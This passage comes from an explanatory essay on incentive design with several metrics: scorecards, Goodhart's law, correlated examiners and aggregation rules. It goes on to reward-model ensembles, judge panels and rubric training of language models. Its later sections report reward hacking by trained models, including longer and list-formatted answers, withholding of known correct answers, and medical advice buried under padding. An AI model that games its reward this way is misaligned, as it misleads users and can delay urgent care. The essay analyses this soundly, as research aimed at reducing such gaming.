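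Budde shows that a weighted sum of the metrics can produce exactly the efforts the principal wants if the set is balanced and the agent is risk-neutral. If no metric is redundant, each one also gets a non-zero weight. Kaplan and Norton had worried that paying managers by a weighted sum would reward those who focused on a few objectives and fell short on others. Budde replies that with a balanced scorecard and the right weights, this would happen only by chance.

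Budde states the first result for any balanced set, but the result fails for some sets with redundant metrics. If the help desk counted closed tickets in two separate systems, the two counts would always move together. The pair would pass the test for balance, yet its congruity would still be 1/4. A scorecard with several overlapping metrics can therefore look balanced without being any harder to game. Having a metric under each of Kaplan and Norton's four headings is not enough either, since one false record might improve several of those metrics.

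Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, offers a simpler test. If there are at least as many metrics as tasks, and enough of the metrics respond to effort in truly different ways, the principal can choose weights that make the agent divide effort in the ideal proportions. Each way of manipulating the metrics counts as a task. The help desk has two useful tasks and one manipulation, so it needs three metrics to guarantee that such weights exist. With two useful tasks and ten manipulations, it would need twelve.

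Thiele's test is sufficient but not necessary. In the table, closures and the survey remove all distortion with only two metrics, because their errors cancel. One perfectly congruent metric would also be enough. A principal with a limited budget might therefore do better to look for a metric that worsens when people game the existing ones than to measure more of the job.

Metrics also cost money to collect. On these figures, the help desk should pay no more than 1/12 for the turnaround score, but up to 2/3 for the audit once it measures both closures and turnaround. Thiele considers whether a principal should invest in better metrics itself or hire a supervisor to collect them. Supervisors may have better access to the information, but they need incentives to gather it, which creates a second agency problem. Hiring a supervisor tends to be best when the available metrics are badly incongruent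 and the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough.

### Noisy metrics and agents who dislike risk

So far, random errors in the metrics haven't mattered, because a risk-neutral agent cares only about average pay. Even a weak audit is then effective, because if it found only a tenth of false closures, the help desk could make the fine ten times as large and still get perfect congruity. But most employees would object to a scheme in which one mistaken audit result could cost them so much.

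In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal must pay a risk-averse agent a premium for bearing the noise in a metric. Suppose closures and turnaround are measured exactly but the audit has random errors, and the employee's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of those errors is 1. The best fine falls from 2 to 1/2, and the weights on closures and turnaround fall from 1 to 1/2. False closures return to 1/2, and the surplus is 1/2 instead of 1. If the audit also finds only a tenth of false closures, with errors of the same size, the surplus is 0.336, against 0.333 with no audit.

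Adding a metric cannot lower the best available surplus, because the principal can still ignore it. But congruity can fall, because the principal may knowingly accept some distortion, including gaming, to make agents' pay less risky. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, show that the best contract trades off congruity against risk. For example, suppose the help desk starts with an expert review that covers only the two useful tasks, in the right proportions, but is noisy enough for risk aversion times variance to equal 2. The best weight is 1/2, which gives 1/2 unit of effort on each useful task, no manipulation and a surplus of 1/2. Adding the exact count of closures raises the surplus to 4/7, or 0.57, but false closures rise from 0 to 2/7 and the congruity of the combined score falls from 1 to 0.84.

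Datar and colleagues also found that making a metric more sensitive to effort doesn't always increase its weight, even if the metric is perfectly congruent. In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, Schnedler (2006) points out that their example also changes the principal's benefit, so it cannot isolate the effect of sensitivity.

Schnedler raises a broader objection to using congruity as a guide. Among metrics that respond equally strongly to effort relative to their random errors, the congruent metric is best if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect each other, but otherwise it generally isn't. When tasks differ in difficulty but don't affect each other, his formula for the surplus implies that the best metric gives hard tasks less weight relative to their value than easy ones, because the same incentive produces less effort on hard tasks.

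In Budde's example, two tasks make each other easier but only one has value. For a sufficiently risk-averse agent, a metric that responds equally to both tasks is better than one that tracks only the valuable task. He argues that metrics should be judged by whether the agent's actual efforts match the ideal ones, which depends on costs as well as on the metrics.

Noise also limits Thiele's counting test. Thiele (2009) explains in *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* that, even with enough metrics, the weights that divide effort ideally are best only if they also make the combined score as precise as possible. Roughly, the random errors in the metrics would have to follow the same pattern as the metrics' responses to effort. There is no obvious reason for an organisation's metrics to have that property, so some distortion will usually remain.

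### Metrics that cannot go into a contract

An employer may trust a metric but be unable to put it in a contract because a court could not verify it. Budde argues that this is common with non-financial metrics, which often come from surveys and have no equivalent of accounting standards. He cites a study in which companies had particular trouble quantifying the customer and learning parts of their scorecards. If a scorecard is balanced and has no redundant metrics, leaving any of them out of the contract makes perfect congruity impossible. If the help desk could not put the audit into the contract, its congruity would drop back to 1/3.

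The company could still promise a discretionary bonus based on the audit. The employee will believe this promise only if the future benefits the company would lose by refusing to pay are worth more than the one bonus it would save. If the company relies on the bonus alone, the bonus has to cover the full cost of the ideal efforts, which is 1. Keeping the arrangement gives the company an extra 2/3 per period compared with a contract based on closures and turnaround, so the promise is credible only if the company's discount rate is at most 67% per period.

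If the formal contract is worth having on its own, this limit is 1 − φ, where φ is the congruity of the metrics in the contract. Better contractual metrics therefore make a purely discretionary bonus less credible, because the company has less to lose from breaking its word. In one of Budde's examples, the contractual metric has a congruity of 0.9, so the company can discount the future by no more than 10%.

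His solution is to keep the formal contract and use the bonus only for what the contract leaves undone. In the help-desk example, the company would pay 1/3 on closures and turnaround and offer a bonus of 2/3 for closing the rest of the gap. The promise is then credible at any discount rate up to 100%, however congruent the contractual metrics are. The analysis assumes the company observes exactly how the employee affects every metric. If its judgement is noisy, an employee who does everything right may still miss the bonus, and the bonus may have to be larger.

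### Mistaken values and unlisted manipulations

The formula uses the principal's view of what is valuable, which may be wrong. Suppose customers don't care about prompt replies, so the true values are (1, 0, 0). With closures, turnaround and the audit at weights 1, 1 and −2, the employee provides the efforts the company asked for, (1, 1, 0). These have a value of 1 and a cost of 1, so the surplus is 0. Closures alone, at the old weight of 1/2, would have given a surplus of 1/4 despite the false closures.

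If prompt replies are instead worth twice what the company thought, the scheme with three metrics gives a surplus of 2, while closures alone would still give only 1/4. So uncertainty about d isn't a general argument against adding metrics. A fuller set lets the principal direct the agent's effort more precisely, which is valuable unless the principal's estimate of d is badly wrong.

Manipulations that nobody has listed are more worrying, because the company's calculation will show perfect congruity. Suppose the employee discovers that splitting one request into several small tickets raises both the closure and turnaround scores and takes the same effort as other work. The employee does solve each small ticket, so the audit finds nothing wrong.

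Before the audit, with weights of 1/3, the employee would have put 2/3 units of effort into false closures and 2/3 into ticket-splitting, and the surplus would have been 1/9. After the audit, false closures stop, but the company has raised the weights on closures and turnaround to 1, so splitting tickets now earns the employee 2 per unit of effort. The employee puts 2 units into it, compared with 4/3 for both manipulations before, and the surplus falls to −1.

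The company did the damage by using the audit's success against one manipulation to justify stronger incentives everywhere. With the audit in place, if it had kept the weights on closures and turnaround at 1/3 and set a fine of 2/3 for false closures, the surplus would have risen from 1/9 to 1/3.

If ticket-splitting is impossible, cautious weights of 1/3 give a surplus of only 5/9, when the company could have had 1. Suppose the company doesn't know whether ticket-splitting is possible, and puts the probability that it is at p. If the fine always cancels the gain from false closures, the best weight on closures and turnaround is 1/(1 + 2p). When p is 1/4, that weight is 2/3.

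## Several measures of the same quality

The help desk's metrics recorded different activities. Principals also add metrics to measure the same quality more than once, as when a school asks a second examiner to mark the same essay. They hope that the errors in one metric will cancel those in another. This works less well when the errors are similar.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each metric equals true quality plus an error. Quality and each error have variance 1, the errors are unrelated to quality, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average of n metrics then has an error with variance:

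v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Each metric's error has a part shared by all the metrics, with variance ρ, and a private part, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging shrinks the private part because positive and negative errors offset each other, but it leaves the shared part unchanged, however many metrics the principal adds.

If the principal selects the candidate with the highest average score, part of the winner's lead comes from quality and the rest from luck. With normal distributions, the share from quality is 1/(1 + v) on average, because quality contributes 1 of the 1 + v units of variance in the scores. The table shows this for a school that picks the highest-scoring of 100 essays, where the average essay has a quality of 0.

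| Examiners | Error variance, v | Real share | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Four, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 3.20 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.07 | 2.05 |

Four independent examiners give the winner a lower score than one examiner would, but they pick a better essay. More than half of that improvement is lost if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because long words impress all of them. Even if the school hires more examiners of the same kind, the share of the winner's score that reflects real quality can't rise above 0.67, the level two independent examiners would reach.

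*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a more general formula that lets the error depend on quality. If c is the covariance between error and quality, the real share becomes (1 + c)/(1 + v + 2c). With four independent examiners and c = 0.2, the real share falls from 0.80 to 0.73. But the winner's true quality rises from 2.24 to 2.34, because examiners who overrate good essays make them easier to pick out. So a low real share is a sign of inflated scores, but not always of a worse choice.

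### Why agreement proves little

A school might try to detect unreliable marks by looking for disagreement between examiners. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that this detects only errors that examiners don't share. In the example, the expected variance of the marks around their average is (1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of examiners and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For four examiners, that is 0.75 if their errors are independent and 0.375 if the correlation is 0.5, so examiners who share more error look more reliable.

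Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared error. If every examiner adds half a mark for long words, the scores are the same as they would be if long words really made an essay half a mark better. The school needs outside evidence of quality to tell these cases apart.

Outside evidence has errors too. If the school compares its examiners with one expert, the expert's errors will look like an error shared by all the examiners. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. The covariance between the two sets of apparent errors then reveals the examiners' real error. Two similar language models would be a poor pair of checks because their errors are probably related.

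### Selecting errors and producing them

The essays in the table existed before anyone marked them. A larger pool would contain more extreme errors, but also better essays. Afrin and Shihab show that if errors have tails no thicker than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where K is the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this limit. With normal distributions, the real share stays the same as the pool grows, because the winner's true quality increases at the same rate as its error.

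Training a policy is different because the policy's outputs change in response to their scores. If four judges score each answer and the reward is the average, a trick that adds one point with a single judge raises the reward by a quarter of a point, while one that adds a point with all four raises it by a full point. Training therefore favours errors that the judges share, and the correlation between their errors on ordinary answers will understate the correlation on the answers that training produces.

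Quality may also stop rising while the shared error can keep growing. Suppose training brings a policy to the third row of the table, with a score of 3.20 and a quality of 1.97, and its quality can't improve further. If the policy then doubles its score by writing longer answers that every judge overrates, the real share of the score falls from 0.62 to 0.31. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain as well behaved at each step as they were at the start. They caution that training can break this condition.

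### Heavy-tailed errors

The figures depend on the assumption of normal distributions, even without an optimizer that looks for errors. In the normal case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", quality continues to rise among ever higher scorers, although its correlation with the score approaches zero. In their "weak" version of Goodhart's law, quality stays below some limit short of its maximum, while in the "strong" version it falls to its minimum.

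Averaging helps less when errors follow a power law, in which the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a). For large x, the average of n independent errors exceeds x about n^(1−a) times as often as a single error does. With four metrics and a = 3, extreme overratings become one-sixteenth as frequent. But large errors in the average still follow the same power law, so if quality is normally distributed, sufficiently high scores still mostly reflect error. A very high average then usually means that one metric was far too high. The median of five independent metrics would be much safer, since at least three would have to be far too high. Neither the median nor the average removes an error shared by all the metrics.

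*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for how selective a principal can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Reaching that level by averaging metrics that each have a correlation of 0.9 would take more than 2,300 of them with independent errors.

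Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong version in which large errors are more likely when quality is low. As the threshold m rises, the expected quality of candidates scoring above it falls in proportion to m^(−(b−1)), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter. A thinner tail makes quality fall faster because a huge error is then stronger evidence of low quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics to reduce the problem but leave the analysis to future work.

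### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers began testing whether it helps to average the scores of several reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Several reward models used together are called an ensemble. In 2023, two studies reached rather different conclusions about whether ensembles prevent reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then used the ensemble's scores either to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers or to train a policy.

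When used to pick the best answer, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, in which the gold score fell as the ensemble's score rose. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among them, prevented this.

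In training, these two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

A penalty for disagreement can only catch errors that the reward models don't share, so its success suggests that most of the harmful errors in this experiment were of that kind. The design made this likely, because the labels came from the same model that later judged the results and so contained no systematic bias for all five reward models to learn. The flipped labels also followed no pattern. Human raters may have consistent biases, such as a preference for confident answers, which all the reward models could learn.

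Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. To make some ensembles more diverse, they pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version into five reward models, again with different seeds. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

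On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of many summaries. A still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. This ranking fits the formula, because separate pretraining should lower ρ. But a second evaluator, a language model not trained on the same comparisons, detected more reward hacking in the trained policies than the first one did. The first evaluator probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

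Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that persisted even with the more diverse ensembles. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from roughly 8% in the human comparisons to about 50% after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. The human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training produced outputs far outside the range the raters had seen.

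Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. These designs save computation, but ensemble members that share most of a network are likely to share its errors too.

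### Panels of judge models

A developer can also replace reward models with a panel of judge models from different companies. These judges differ more in their training than reward models with different seeds do, so one might expect their errors to be nearly independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled.

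The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas with independent judges the expected number of such items was less than one. A majority vote would have been about 94% accurate if the errors had been independent, but it was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

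Some of these items divided the human annotators too, so the majority label may not always be right. But Kohli estimated that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. The study measured how accurately the panel judged fixed items and did not test what happens when a policy trains on the panel's verdicts.

Afrin and Shihab came a little closer to that question by using five judges to select among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the average of all five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges averaged (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average score was also less inflated for the selected answer than a single judge's score. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel missed most of the problems it could have got right. None of the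 five other ways of using the judges' scores did reliably better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was weak (only 3% were correct), so these results may not apply to stronger models.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. Yue and Vance trained two small language models to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so they also tested stricter judges. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers.

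At this strictness, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the model could already name. One judge rejected the correct answers for eleven of them. After training on that judge's verdicts, the model refused to answer 98% of unseen questions about former capitals it could name before training. When the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. Training had lowered the quality of its answers by teaching it to withhold correct ones, without any manipulation of the judge.

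Using a panel of judges did not solve this. On one dataset, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Yue and Vance trained models on a majority vote of five judges with the same overall strictness. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. Strictness alone explains part of this. When Yue and Vance instead combined a correct answer key with random rejections, tuned to make the models abstain as often as under the strict judges, the models refused 19% and 50%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates were about the same in both cases, so they would not have revealed the problem.

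Errors about individual answers did much less damage. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorized particular wrong answers that one judge accepted. In this setting, averaging would mostly remove errors like these and leave the shared doubts, which did carry over to new questions. One judge's preference for full sentences also carried over, but a panel could dilute a preference like that if the other judges lacked it.

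Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same pattern holds for long, open-ended answers. Afrin and Shihab's small experiment on training with a panel was inconclusive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that updating the judges as the policy changes may not remove shared errors, because policies and judges that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

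Of the remedies Yue and Vance tested that needed neither a judge nor an answer key, the most successful was to sample each untrained model 32 times and use its most common answer as the key if at least 20 samples agreed. Models trained this way scored only 0.2 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than models trained with the real answer key, and refused questions on 9% and 11% of the former capitals they knew. The method needs some labelled questions to check how many samples should agree. One model was overconfident on one dataset and needed a stricter threshold.

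### Surrogation

Using several measures of one quality may also affect how people think about it. Accounting researchers call treating a measure as if it were the goal "surrogation", as when a manager comes to think of customer satisfaction as a survey score. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found experimentally that people paid on a single measure of a strategic goal were more prone to surrogation than people paid on several measures of the same goal.

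A likely explanation is that having several imperfect measures reminds people that none of them is the goal. If so, the measures can help even when their errors aren't independent. Averaging two customer surveys with the same bias would be nearly useless, but a manager who sees them give different scores may still remember that neither score is satisfaction itself. This would reduce gaming by people who have confused the measure with the goal, but not by people who know the difference and want the bonus anyway. Averaging the scores of several judge models is unlikely to have a similar effect on the model being trained, because its reward is a single number.

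## How scores are combined: sums, minimums and all-must-pass rules

To reward an agent on several metrics, a principal has to combine the scores into a single reward. The aggregation rule determines how much the agent gains from improving each score, so the same metrics can produce quite different behaviour under different rules.

### Marginal rewards

Suppose a building owner pays a contractor to service lifts, and an inspector checks each service against five pass-or-fail items. Adjusting the emergency brake is hard, while the other four, such as greasing the doors, are easy. The contractor currently passes the brake item on 30% of services and each easy item on 80%, and the results are independent.

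Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the owner pays a fifth of the fee for each item passed. If wᵢ is the weight on item i, W is the sum of the weights and pᵢ is the chance of passing item i, the marginal reward is:

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ/W

This rate is the same however hard the item is and however well the contractor does on the rest. Under an all-must-pass rule, the owner pays the full fee if all five items pass and nothing otherwise. The marginal reward for an item is then the chance that the other four pass:

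∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = ∏ pⱼ, over all items j other than i

The table shows these rates as shares of the fee. The last column assumes that the brake passes on only 1% of services.

| Item | Weighted sum | All must pass | All must pass, brake at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Each easy item | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Suppose ten extra minutes of work would either make one easy item certain to pass or raise the brake's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and the contractor will do the work only if it earns, on average, more than 2% of the fee. Under the weighted sum, ten minutes earns 4% on an easy item and 1% on the brake. The contractor therefore makes all the easy items certain to pass, does no extra work on the brake and collects 86% of the fee on average. Under the all-must-pass rule, making the first easy item certain to pass earns 3%, and making the last one certain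 earns 6%. Once all the easy items are certain to pass, each ten minutes on the brake earns 5%, so the contractor keeps working until the brake is certain to pass too.

If the brake passes on 1% of services and the contractor can hardly improve that rate, the all-must-pass rule fails badly. Perfecting all four easy items would raise the expected fee from 0.4% to 1%, far too little to justify forty minutes' work. The contractor makes no extra effort and has little reason to maintain even the current standard. Under a weighted sum, the contractor would at least have done the easy items.

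If items receive graded scores, the owner could base payment on the lowest. The contractor then earns nothing for improving any other item until the lowest catches up. If the lowest score cannot be raised, the contractor has no incentive to improve the rest. When items are pass-or-fail, paying by the lowest score is the same as requiring every item to pass.

A compromise is to sort the items into groups, apply the all-must-pass rule within each group and add up the results. An item's marginal reward is then its group's share of the total weight, multiplied by the chance that the rest of its group passes. If the brake and one easy item form a group worth 40% of the fee, the marginal reward is 0.32 for the brake and 0.12 for its partner. It is 0.38 for each of the three items in the other group, even if the brake item is impossible to pass. The contractor can therefore still earn 60% of the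 fee without ever adjusting a brake properly.

### Thresholds or better weights

Kaplan and Norton distrusted weighted sums for managers' bonuses and proposed a version of the all-must-pass rule. According to Budde, they wanted companies to pay a bonus only if the manager reached a minimum level on each of a set of critical measures. They thought a discretionary reward, guided by an assessment of how results had differed from the budget, might be even better.

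Budde argued that a weighted sum is enough if the scorecard is balanced and the weights are right. In the lift example, this works if the owner puts a weight of 0.5 on the brake and 0.125 on each easy item. Ten minutes on any item then earns 2.5% of the fee, so the contractor does all the work. If the brake were impossible to complete, the contractor would still have an incentive to do the other items.

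However, the owner needs to know how hard it is to get the brake to pass. If ten minutes of work raises the brake's chance of passing by only 3 percentage points, that work earns 1.5% under these weights and the contractor skips it. Under the all-must-pass rule, the same work would earn 3% once the other items were certain to pass. Budde's proof also assumes that the principal's benefit is a weighted sum of the agent's efforts. That assumption fits a lift poorly, because well-greased doors don't make up for a faulty brake.

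Thresholds require knowledge too. If the owner sets one too high, the contractor gives up, and if it is too low, the contractor has no reason to go beyond it. Holmstrom and Milgrom objected in 1987 that a single-task contract with one wage above a threshold and another below it needs very precise knowledge of the agent and can perform badly if the assumptions are slightly wrong (quoted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*). The all-must-pass rule is also risky for the contractor, who would probably demand a higher fee. At the original standards, the contractor would collect the lift fee on only 12% of services, while the weighted sum would pay 70% of the fee on average.

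### Agents who prefer to specialise

Choosing weights is harder when agents differ in ways the principal can't observe. Suppose some lift contractors find the brake hard and others find the electrical check hard. To make both kinds do all the work, a weighted sum would have to put more than 0.4 on each of those two items and more than 0.1 on each of the other three. These weights add up to more than the whole fee, so the owner would have to raise it. The all-must-pass rule needs no adjustment, because the whole fee depends on whichever item a contractor would otherwise fail.

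Ederer and colleagues study a more extreme case. An agent has two tasks that compete for the same effort. One costs λ times as much effort per unit as the other, and only the agent knows which. The principal wants both done, and gets a benefit of:

(δ · smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

A larger δ means that the principal cares more about balance. Suppose λ is 1.5, δ is 3 and the principal pays 1 per unit of either task. The agent does one unit of the easier task and none of the other, which gives the principal a benefit of 0.25. Doing 0.4 units of each would have been equally hard for the agent and given the principal a benefit of 0.4.

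If the principal knew that the agent found the second task harder, it could pay 1.5 per unit for that task, and the agent would be willing to do both. But an agent who finds the second task easier would like this contract even better and would do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published menu of linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. This is a problem only if the principal values balance enough, because specialisation is efficient when δ is below λ.

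MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, changed the aggregation rule instead. In their model, too, the tasks are substitutes for the agent and complements for the principal, and the agent has private information about which task it prefers. Each task either succeeds or fails, which makes it possible to work out the best contract. They found that this contract must make the agent see the tasks as complements by giving large rewards only for success on several tasks. The more the tasks complement each other for the principal, the more strongly the contract rewards joint success.

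MacDonald and Marx also found that the best pay scheme is typically nonmonotone, meaning that an extra success can reduce pay. Paying little for success at only one task would deter a specialist. But it would also tempt an agent who had failed at one task to hide a success at the other, if the agent could do so.

### A weighted sum in medical training

Developers who train language models on rubrics mostly use a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

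R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge model marks criterion i as met, and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights. For example, a rubric might give weights of 5, 3 and 2 to good features and −4 to recommending an unnecessary scan. An answer with the first two features and the fault would then score (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 0.4.

The paper, from September 2026, argues that this rule encourages a policy to replace hard items with easy ones. A reminder to drink fluids takes very little effort to produce, but it might earn as much as working out how urgently a patient needs care. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.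 The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

They then scored the policy in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with written grading criteria. The coverage score used detailed criteria written for each question, much like the training rubrics. The appropriateness score used separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a second set of runs with the same settings, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

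The answers had become about four times as long. In one example, advice to call emergency services appeared only after more than 2,000 characters. In another, the policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers also measured the incentive directly, by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. The table compares the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first sorts the same criteria into groups, without rewording them, and applies the all-must-pass rule within each group. The second, the researchers' own method ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each one as a short description of what a good answer achieves. It also adds a "failure clause" naming something that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Both alternatives add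 up the results of two to five groups.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase raised each reward by about 1, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, name one relevant item without analysing it, and end up with a much higher reward. Grouping removed the reward for the mention but did not penalise deleting the key advice. Many of the untrained answers may already have been failing the group that contained this advice, in which case deleting it could not lower their reward further.

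### Changing only the aggregation

The next table shows the results of training with different rewards. Each figure is the average of three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
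| Same criteria, all-must-pass groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The cleanest comparisons left the criteria unchanged. Sorting them into all-must-pass groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7, almost exactly as much as ProRubric. The tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone did not cause the loss. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

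These results favour dropping the weighted sum, but not necessarily replacing it with an all-must-pass rule. ProRubric did about as well when the judge gave partial credit for each group, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that the all-must-pass rule is better. The marginal-reward formula suggests that all-must-pass training should complete nearly finished groups first, and it did, but training on the weighted sum did too.

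The single-group version resembles the lift contract with the impossible brake. For about two thirds of the questions, all eight answers received the same reward. In this kind of training, the policy learns from differences in reward between the eight answers, so it learned nothing about medicine from those questions. As a result, coverage was lower, though still higher than under the weighted sum.

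In the experiment with triple weights, the researchers also set the weight on formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and penalized needless tests, yet appropriateness did not improve. This is only weak evidence against Budde's reply to Kaplan and Norton, because the researchers chose one set of weights by hand and had no way to calculate the best ones.

ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material in one group after a failure in another. The sum can't be the whole explanation, because the single-group version doesn't have one and stopped at almost the same level. An incomplete rubric may explain some of the rest. When the researchers added a criterion that the answer stay on topic and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2 under the weighted sum and 43.1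 under ProRubric. They did not count this as part of their method, because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

A rubric can also select answers for a model to imitate, instead of serving as a reward. The researchers trained a model on a published set of such answers, each the highest-scoring of six. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, matched ProRubric's coverage, and beat the untrained model on tests of writing, dialogue and research questions. However, it scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on medical exam questions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, the model trained by imitation scored 12 points below the untrained one on a graduate-level science test. With Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

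The size of the collapse depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge model not used in training. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure, against 0.65 for the average physician, but it did noticeably worse on complex answers. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8 points under the weighted sum. Two other judges compared whole answers without a rubric. Both rated the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained on the weighted sum, but only one rated ProRubric's answers above the untrained model's.

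### Domains where the collapse was smaller or absent

The researchers repeated the comparison on 200 questions each in science, general dialogue and writing. They used four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition.

| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
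| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

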